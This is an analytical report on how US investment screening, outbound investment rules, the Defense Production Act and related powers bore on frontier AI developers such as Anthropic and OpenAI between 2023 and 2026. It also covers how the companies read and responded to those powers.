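| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority |

There is no public evidence that CFIUS reviewed, changed or blocked any of these investments. This is only weak evidence that it did not, because the committee must keep filings confidential, including the fact that a company has filed. Its annual report shows that Qatari investors filed no full notices in 2025, but that the committee handled one Qatari deal involving critical technology, which must have been filed as a short declaration. That deal could have been the September 2025 investment in Anthropic or an unrelated one.

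The developers could also have avoided a review by limiting what the funds received. In a message to Anthropic's staff that leaked in July 2025, Amodei said the Middle East could supply $100 billion or more and that he wanted purely financial investment that gave the funds no leverage over the company. An investment on those terms could fall outside the committee's jurisdiction.

Anthropic's later share structure made foreign control even harder. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders' company would hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust would choose a majority of the board. A separate class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, has no vote. Anthropic presents the trust as a way to protect its public mission, but the arrangement would also prevent a foreign fund from taking control by buying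 ordinary shares.

### American money in Chinese AI

On August 9, 2023, less than three months before the reporting mandate, Biden used IEEPA to order controls on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. According to the order, American investors bring Chinese companies intangible benefits as well as money. A well-known venture firm may, for example, help a start-up recruit engineers and find customers.

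Treasury's regulations took effect on January 2, 2025. They prohibit Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences. They also prohibit investment in those developing models of any size meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Americans may invest in companies developing other models trained with more than 10²³ operations, but must notify Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.

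An American could fund a Chinese company developing a model trained with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, such as the earlier example with 100 billion parameters, but would have to tell Treasury. The general prohibition starts at a tenth of the 2023 mandate's threshold, so the government forbade Americans to finance some Chinese models that an American developer could have trained without reporting.

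The US Treasury received about 100 notifications in roughly the first 21 months of the program, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). They came from venture firms, asset managers, banks, entrepreneurs and individual investors. The total does not measure how much investment the rules prevented, because an investor who abandons a deal has nothing to report.

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, enacted on December 18, 2025, added Title VIII to the DPA, so a president can no longer end the legal authority for these controls by revoking Biden's order. In October 2026 Treasury proposed regulations to implement the act, with comments due by December 7. The proposal would tighten limits on AI, chip and biotechnology deals in China and Russia, according to *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026).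 Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* calls the proposal's prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly taken a lighter approach to technology controls.

These rules put little pressure on American frontier developers. They would affect a company that bought part of a Chinese AI company or formed a joint venture to train large models in China. Otherwise, developers can borrow, hire, train and release models as before. They may benefit because the rules deny their Chinese competitors some money and advice, though China has plenty of its own capital.

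Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, identifies a gap in both the inbound and outbound rules. The rules apply to transactions, but using open-source software doesn't require one. A Chinese company can download a model that an American developer has published without investing in the developer or taking money from an American investor.

### How much leverage CFIUS has

CFIUS can influence who owns a developer and what a foreign shareholder may see or decide. It cannot order a developer to train a model, cancel a training run or release its weights to the military. At most, it could attach such a condition to a foreign investment, which the developer can usually avoid by declining the investment. The Institute thinks the government is unlikely to use CFIUS to track or license frontier models directly.

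The leverage officials gain from being able to block a foreign investment depends on what other funding the developer can get. A company with several American offers loses little if it has to reject a Gulf fund, but one that has already signed huge computing contracts may have no good substitute, and officials could demand a great deal in return for approval. A public stock offering weakens that leverage by giving the company access to many more American investors. Anthropic raised about $81 billion from its offering in November 2026, more than six times the size of the funding round in which Qatar first invested.

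If a foreign investor with access to technical information never filed with CFIUS, the committee can review the investment years later. Forcing the investor to sell its stake might embarrass the developer and discourage other foreign funds, though the company would keep the money invested. Between 2023 and 2025, a developer therefore had good reason to expect trouble over a stake with ties to China, but little reason to think that CFIUS could take over its research.

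### Faster approval for allied investors

On February 21, 2025, Trump issued a memorandum called the America First Investment Policy. It promised a "fast-track" process for investment from allied and partner countries in American advanced technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program*. The law firm Pillsbury says the policy covers sovereign wealth funds but requires investors to avoid partnering with American adversaries.

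In May 2025 Treasury announced the Known Investor Program, under which CFIUS would collect information about frequent investors before they filed a deal. It published proposed criteria in February 2026. Eligibility would depend on an investor's history with the committee and its ties to adversaries, and would not be limited to named countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Gulf funds have an obvious interest in qualifying. UAE investors filed 61 notices from 2023 through 2025, and in 2025 they ranked among the top three national groups by number of distinct transactions.

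Under the program, a fund that has answered the committee's questions in advance may get a quicker decision, but the government can still impose conditions on the investment or prohibit it. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* explains that officials want to keep that power because investment from an allied country can serve an adversary's interests. In one case, a Chinese investment firm owned the German company that was trying to buy another German business with operations in the United States.

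The policy made the threat of a blocked Gulf investment less credible to American developers. It put more pressure on the funds to give up Chinese partners in exchange for easier access to American AI, much as G42 had done for chips. The UAE and Qatar were also deepening their AI cooperation with Washington in November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026).

The policy changed well before the new procedure was fully in place. The program was still a pilot in September 2026, and Treasury expected to introduce it fully in 2027, according to *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026). By that September, the Gulf funds had already invested in all three developers.

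## How AI companies read these powers between 2023 and 2025

Board minutes and legal advice would be the best evidence of whether AI executives expected the government to use these powers, but companies rarely publish either. Outsiders have to rely on public statements, accounts from investors and former employees, official documents, and what the companies did. Statements made at the time deserve more weight than later recollections, and a frontier developer's leaders knew more about its expectations than outside observers did.

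### First reactions to the order

The day after Biden signed the 2023 order, the White House (2023) published a page of statements praising it. Microsoft's Brad Smith called it "another critical step forward", and Alphabet's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, was confident that his company's existing practices would fit the order's principles. The White House chose which statements to publish and included none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. In Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*, an Amazon spokesperson promised to help the company's government customers carry out the order. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon did not mention compulsion in these statements, and Smith, like Amazon, brought up his company's work with the government.

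Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), a blog post from November 5, welcomed new work for federal standards-setters and a program to give academics computing power. The post did not mention the DPA or the reporting duty, although Anthropic was one of the few companies building the kind of models the duty targeted. It described the company's safety policy as a possible prototype for regulation and "not as an alternative to regulation". The post contains no sign that Anthropic feared government control, but that doesn't prove the company was unworried, because a developer with that fear might still ask for mild rules to head off harsh ones.

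Trade groups were blunter than the companies. NetChoice, whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta, called the order "a knee-jerk reaction to wrap AI in red tape", according to The Washington Times (2023). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned agencies to respect the major questions doctrine, but it singled out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had no role in the reporting mandate. Amazon and Google were polite in their own statements while a group they funded was hostile, so company statements are an incomplete guide to what companies thought. But even NetChoice complained of bureaucracy and lost innovation and did not predict a government takeover.

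### Comments on the proposed rule

The comments on BIS's September 2024 proposal are better evidence because the commenters had read the details and had specific requests. Three trade groups filed comments on October 11, 2024, the deadline, and none disputed that the DPA authorized the rule.

CCIA (2024), the technology association that later supported Anthropic in court, asked for reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, 60 days to answer follow-up questions instead of 30, and a safer way to submit secrets than email. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) asked for annual reports. It said BIS's estimate of 333 hours a year was too low because a company would need input from its computing, testing, sales forecasting and legal teams. All three groups wanted assurance that the reports would be exempt from disclosure under the Freedom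 of Information Act.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024) made similar requests and also commented on the survey questions. It wanted companies to be able to explain how they reduced a model's risks "rather than focusing on the concept of a 'pause'" in development or deployment. It also asked BIS not to overstate the role of outside evaluators, who usually can't decide whether a model is fit to release. These remarks suggest that BIS had asked developers, or planned to ask them, under what conditions they would stop work on a model. If so, the survey came closer to the subject of control than the order's text did, though the association treated this as a matter of wording.

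These groups had reason to hold back because their members depended on BIS for export licenses. They also represented hundreds of companies, so it's unclear which requests came from a frontier developer. But if the industry had seen the reports as preparation for state control, it would probably have objected to more than the schedule.

Law firms could be more direct when advising clients. Dorsey & Whitney (2024) wrote that the rule restricted nothing by itself but would collect information that "could lead to further regulation" of cross-border AI work. *Proposed AI Reporting Requirements* (2024), an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, highlighted BIS's view that the government must be ready to act so that reliable models are available to the defense industry. A general counsel who read both would have expected more rules and perhaps some pressure to serve defense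 suppliers.

### What Altman told Congress

Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke publicly about government control more than most of his peers. In May 2023, five months before the order, he suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models, which would have been more control than the order imposed.

By May 2025 his position had changed. He told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. "We need the space to innovate and to move quickly," he said, according to Tech Brew (2025). The article reported that the hearing focused more on beating China than on AI's dangers. Two months earlier, OpenAI had proposed that developers voluntarily work with the federal government on testing in return for relief from state AI laws. OpenAI would have had less reason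 to offer access to its models in trade if it had feared an imminent order to hand them over.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the near future of AI. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, was likely by about 2027. In a summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he predicted that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He imagined developers joining a national effort more or less willingly, in a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

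Others had discussed the idea too. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essay a useful "synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations", but noted that it relied on a great deal of speculation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government could secure such a program, likewise says that people in Silicon Valley's AI scene had discussed one for years.

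This is good evidence that people near the leading developers took the prospect seriously, but not that the developers themselves planned for it. Aschenbrenner had been a researcher, not an executive. He based his forecast on how superhuman AI would change the balance of military power, so he would have predicted a government project even if Biden had not asked anyone for reports. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) disputed the assumptions behind the 2027 date, and the forecast of a government project depends heavily on that date. Aschenbrenner had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which gave him a reason to emphasize rapid progress, though it would be odd for an investor in AI companies to advertise a government takeover.

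*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review by Dubach on a personal blog, found that by May 21, 2026, the developers had not merged and the government had not used the DPA for such a project. The forecast could still come true by 2028.

### The meetings Andreessen and Horowitz described

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a large venture capital firm, made the most direct claim that officials threatened control. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes them as saying that they had met President Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, among others. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates the meetings to May 2024.

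They first told the story on their own podcast in July 2024, while explaining why they supported Trump. According to Fortune (2024), they had warned officials that regulating the technology itself might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. An official supposedly replied that "we classified whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era" and could do it again. Andreessen also accused the administration of creating an "OPEC of AI", a cartel of a few large companies, but in that version he described the cartel as a result the policy would have.

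After the election, Andreessen attributed the plan to the officials themselves. In an interview with Joe Rogan, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, he said they had told him not to fund AI start-ups, because there would be two or three companies "and we're just gonna control them". In December he repeated the accusation to the journalist Bari Weiss and called the meetings "absolutely horrifying".

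Altman denied the broader claim on Weiss's podcast soon afterward. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said that OpenAI and other companies had met with administration officials, who had never proposed letting only a few companies build AI and then telling those companies what to do.

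Altman was describing his own meetings, so his denial doesn't establish what officials told Andreessen. He also had an interest in denying that OpenAI had sought protection from competitors. But if the government had decided to control two or three companies, OpenAI would almost certainly have been one of them, and Altman said nobody had told him of such a plan. He was also critical of the administration, and in the same interview he questioned whether it was competent enough to carry out the plan.

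Andreessen and Horowitz also had interests at stake. Their firm invests in start-ups, which would suffer most if the government favored large developers, and they were explaining a controversial endorsement. TechCrunch pointed out that others at the meetings might remember them differently. It is plausible that an official did mention nuclear classification, perhaps carelessly or to win an argument. An investor in the meeting might not have known how little the law supported classifying private research.

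The firm's investments suggest that it did not treat the warning as settled policy. In September 2024, four months after the meetings, it helped fund Safe Superintelligence, a company founded that June to build extremely powerful AI. An investor who believed that officials would stop new AI companies from succeeding should not have invested, unless he expected Trump to win and change the policy. Andreessen also responded by backing Trump, so if the warning was a threat, it led to political resistance instead of cooperation.

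### Signals from the government

Official statements were milder than the Andreessen account. White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan told Boak in January 2024, as the reporting duty began, "we're not trying to upend the apple cart". He said the administration wanted regulators to be ready to manage the technology.

Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on October 24, 2024. It directed the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, and told intelligence agencies to help developers protect themselves from foreign spies. It also asked CFIUS to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to valuable training techniques, and promised American companies new to defense work an easier path to government contracts. Nearly everything in the memorandum that directly concerned developers was an offer rather than a requirement, though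 a developer could still read it as proof that the government now saw its work as a national security asset and would eventually seek to control it.

On November 19, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the strongest public call for a government project. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The Army controlled the wartime Manhattan Project, but the commission proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give items in the AI supply chain a DX rating, the highest priority under Title I of the DPA.

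That rating would mostly have benefited a frontier developer, because it would have helped whoever worked on the project get chips and electrical equipment ahead of other buyers. An order to the developer itself could have carried the same rating, but the commission emphasized money and speed. The commission had no power to carry out any of this.

Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to use AI in scientific research, and described the two as comparably urgent. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies joined by agreement and remained privately owned.

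### What the companies did

The table lists the main official events alongside changes in the companies' policies on military use, their defense partnerships and their agreements on model testing.

| Date | Government action | Company action |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announces an AI cybersecurity contest | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agree to help |
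| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs the order containing the reporting mandate | |
| January 10, 2024 | | OpenAI drops "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses |
| January 26, 2024 | BIS sends its survey | |
| June 2024 | | Anthropic announces exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence; OpenAI puts a former NSA director on its board |
| August 29, 2024 | The AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI sign them |
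| September 11, 2024 | BIS publishes its proposed rule | |
| October 24, 2024 | Biden signs the national security memorandum | |
| November 4, 2024 | | Meta opens its Llama models to US defense agencies and contractors |
| November 7, 2024 | | Anthropic and Palantir announce a plan to supply Claude to intelligence and defense agencies |
| November 19, 2024 | The commission calls for an AGI program | |
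| December 4, 2024 | | OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril announce joint work on defenses against drones |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order | |
| February 4, 2025 | | Google drops its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance |
| June and July 2025 | The Pentagon offers agreements worth up to $200 million each | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI accept |
| August 2025 | | OpenAI and Anthropic offer their models to federal agencies for $1 |

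### What the timing can show

A reader could see a pattern in the timing. OpenAI relaxed its ban on military use 72 days after Biden signed the order and 16 days before BIS sent the survey. Meta and Anthropic announced their defense plans within two weeks of the national security memorandum.

But the government published a proposed rule, a presidential memorandum and a commission report between September 11 and November 19, 2024, so anything a company did that autumn was bound to come soon after one of them. A presidential election also took place on November 5. Companies usually negotiate partnerships for months before announcing them, so the memorandum probably came too late to cause Anthropic's agreement with Palantir.

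The first entries in the table also fit the theory poorly. OpenAI was working with DARPA before Biden signed the order. The company said it made its January 2024 change because its old blanket ban had seemed to rule out work it approved of, including cybersecurity. It kept its ban on using the models to develop weapons. The survey can't have prompted the change unless OpenAI knew about it in advance, and it included no questions about sales to the military.

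Companies took on more defense work after a new president revoked the 2023 mandate. Google dropped its weapons pledge 15 days after the revocation, and by the end of July four developers had Pentagon agreements. This is rough evidence against the theory that companies took on defense work mainly to protect themselves from the powers behind the mandate, because the revocation should then have reduced their interest somewhat. They could still have feared the statutes themselves, which the revocation did not change. But the theory then predicts more defense work whether the government signals that it will use its powers or that it won't, so it is almost impossible to test.

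The mandate is more likely to have influenced the testing agreements. They covered the same subject, and both companies that signed them were likely recipients of the survey. A developer that already had to report its own test results gave up little by letting the government run tests, and might have hoped to win some trust. But both companies had made similar promises in July 2023, before the mandate, and neither withdrew from its testing agreement when Trump revoked the order.

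The companies' largest investments suggest that they did not expect a takeover. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers in the United States, where the government could easily find and control them. A company that thought seizure likely would have had reason to spread its computers more widely or own fewer of them, even though foreign sites have their own problems, including export licenses for the chips, and the Constitution would require the government to pay for property it seized. Investors seem to have been equally unconcerned, since they valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and at $300 billion the following March.

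### Other reasons to work with the Pentagon

Money explains part of the shift. Dubach, in a separate article, reports that the Pentagon's AI budget rose from $1.8 billion to $13.4 billion in fiscal 2026. Much of the larger figure is for drones and other autonomous vehicles, so model developers could hope to sell less than the increase suggests. Their agreements were small. An agreement worth at most $200 million over two years brings in about $100 million a year, or 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue rate, which Dubach puts at roughly $14 billion. The companies were probably more interested in later contracts, and in access to classified networks and security approvals, which are hard for latecomers to obtain.

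Once OpenAI had relaxed its ban on military use, rivals with stricter policies risked losing defense business to it. In December 2024, Palantir and Anduril were discussing a joint bidding group with OpenAI, SpaceX and others to take business from Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Boeing, according to Fortune (2024).

Concern about China was shaping the industry's dealings with Washington before the mandate existed. In July 2023 Andreessen described two kinds of conversation with officials (Fortune, 2023). In one, officials wanted to damage the technology companies. When someone raised China, it became "a completely different conversation" and they wanted American AI to succeed. Meta's decision fits this explanation especially well because it came three days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model. Google also cited global competition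 when it dropped its pledge. An executive may sincerely worry about China and also know that saying so is good for business, so public statements can't be used to separate the two motives.

Political change best explains some of what happened in 2025. In October David Sacks, the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), Amodei responded with a public statement that cited the $200 million Pentagon agreement, Claude's use on classified networks and the $1 offer to civilian agencies. He also noted that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI plan. By then Anthropic was using its defense work as proof of good faith to an administration that distrusted it.

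That episode makes it harder to separate commercial from coercive explanations, because companies court officials both to gain benefits and to avoid harm. By late 2025 there is fair evidence that Anthropic worried about the administration's displeasure, but very little evidence that any developer chose a particular policy because it feared a particular statute.

### The July 2024 estimates and what followed

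In July 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, an outside observer, estimated how likely the government was to use each of its existing powers to track or license frontier AI. It concluded, in short, that those powers could not support a complete system.

| Power | Estimate in July 2024 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DPA as a whole | Already in use for tracking; some further use reasonably likely | Trump ended the reporting mandate; no known replacement under the DPA |
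| DPA Title I, used for licensing | Unlikely | Not used for licensing; Hegseth threatened to use the DPA for military access |
| Export controls | New uses likely soon | A short-lived control on weights, the June 2026 order against Anthropic, and a rule on remote access to chips |
| IEEPA | Already in use for checks on cloud customers | Commerce never finished the rule |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Unlikely | No known use on AI |
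| Conditions on federal contracts | Reasonably likely | Officials demanded "any lawful use" and politically neutral models |
| FTC powers | Somewhat likely for tracking, unlikely for licensing | A 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots |
| CFIUS | Unlikely to track or license models directly | No known use for either |
| Atomic Energy Act | Somewhat unlikely | No known use on AI |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Not assessed | Used against Anthropic |
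| Invention secrecy | Not assessed | No publicly documented order on an AI invention |

The Institute was most clearly right about export controls. It described how BIS could act immediately by private letter, and noted an argument that giving someone access to a model might count as unlawful support for a weapons program or foreign military intelligence. Commerce used a letter in 2026, though on other legal grounds. The Institute discussed restrictions on publishing a model or its weights in more detail than a ban on foreigners typing questions into one.

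The Institute had imagined the government using contract conditions to require contractors to develop AI more safely. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of ideological neutrality, and Hegseth's "any lawful use" requirement followed in January 2026. The government had the bargaining power the Institute described, but used it to make developers remove restrictions.

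The Institute did not discuss supply-chain exclusion, one of the two powers that later hurt a developer most. It came close when it suggested that the government might forbid contractors to deal with AI companies that broke the government's conditions. The Institute called this idea "novel and aggressive" but thought it would probably survive in court. Hegseth's boycott in February 2026 was similar, but he had not first written any such condition into the contracts.

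These estimates concern officials' behavior, and nobody knows how many executives read them. But if a specialist who set out to include every plausible power overlooked this one, the companies probably did too. A developer that relied on the Institute's survey in 2024 would have prepared for more reports and tighter export rules, but not for the government to label it a supply chain risk.

### Reading 2026 back into 2023

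Hindsight from the events of 2026 is a large part of why the early fears look prophetic and the companies' cooperation looks prudent. One administration issued the 2023 mandate. The next ended it on its first day and later issued the ultimatum and the export order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) contrasts that administration's removal of oversight in January 2025 with its use of "ever more drastic levers of state power" by June 2026. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the policy volatile. If specialists had trouble following the policy from week to week, no company could have predicted it three years ahead.

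Events in 2026 also gave Andreessen's story more credibility than they should have. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative outlet, reports that a clip of his 2024 remarks resurfaced around March 1, just after the government moved to exclude Anthropic. Sacks replied "True" in a post that drew nearly 60 million views. But Sacks was a private investor in May 2024 and offered no new account of the meetings. His endorsement shows that the story was useful to the administration in its fight with Anthropic, which had hired former Biden officials.

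OpenAI's behavior in 2026 is closer to what a credible threat should produce. It announced a Pentagon deal hours after the government said it would blacklist Anthropic, though OpenAI said the deal contained the same restrictions in another form (Fortune, 2026). In July Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the administration before releasing a model, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). In September he called the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process" (Axios, 2026, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). The public record from 2023 to 2025 contains no comparable case of a developer changing an unreleased model at the government's request. OpenAI may also have wanted a closer relationship with the government for its own reasons.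 Fortune reported in June 2026 that Altman had been privately suggesting a government ownership stake to officials.

In 2026, Altman said it had seemed to him "for a long time" that AGI might be better as a government project, according to comments relayed by Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. This was a recollection of what he thought might be desirable, not what he expected. He said nationalization didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory". He had just signed a Pentagon contract and had reason to sound calm, but he said this the weekend after Hegseth's ultimatum expired, when the threat of state control was more visible than at any time between 2023 and 2025.
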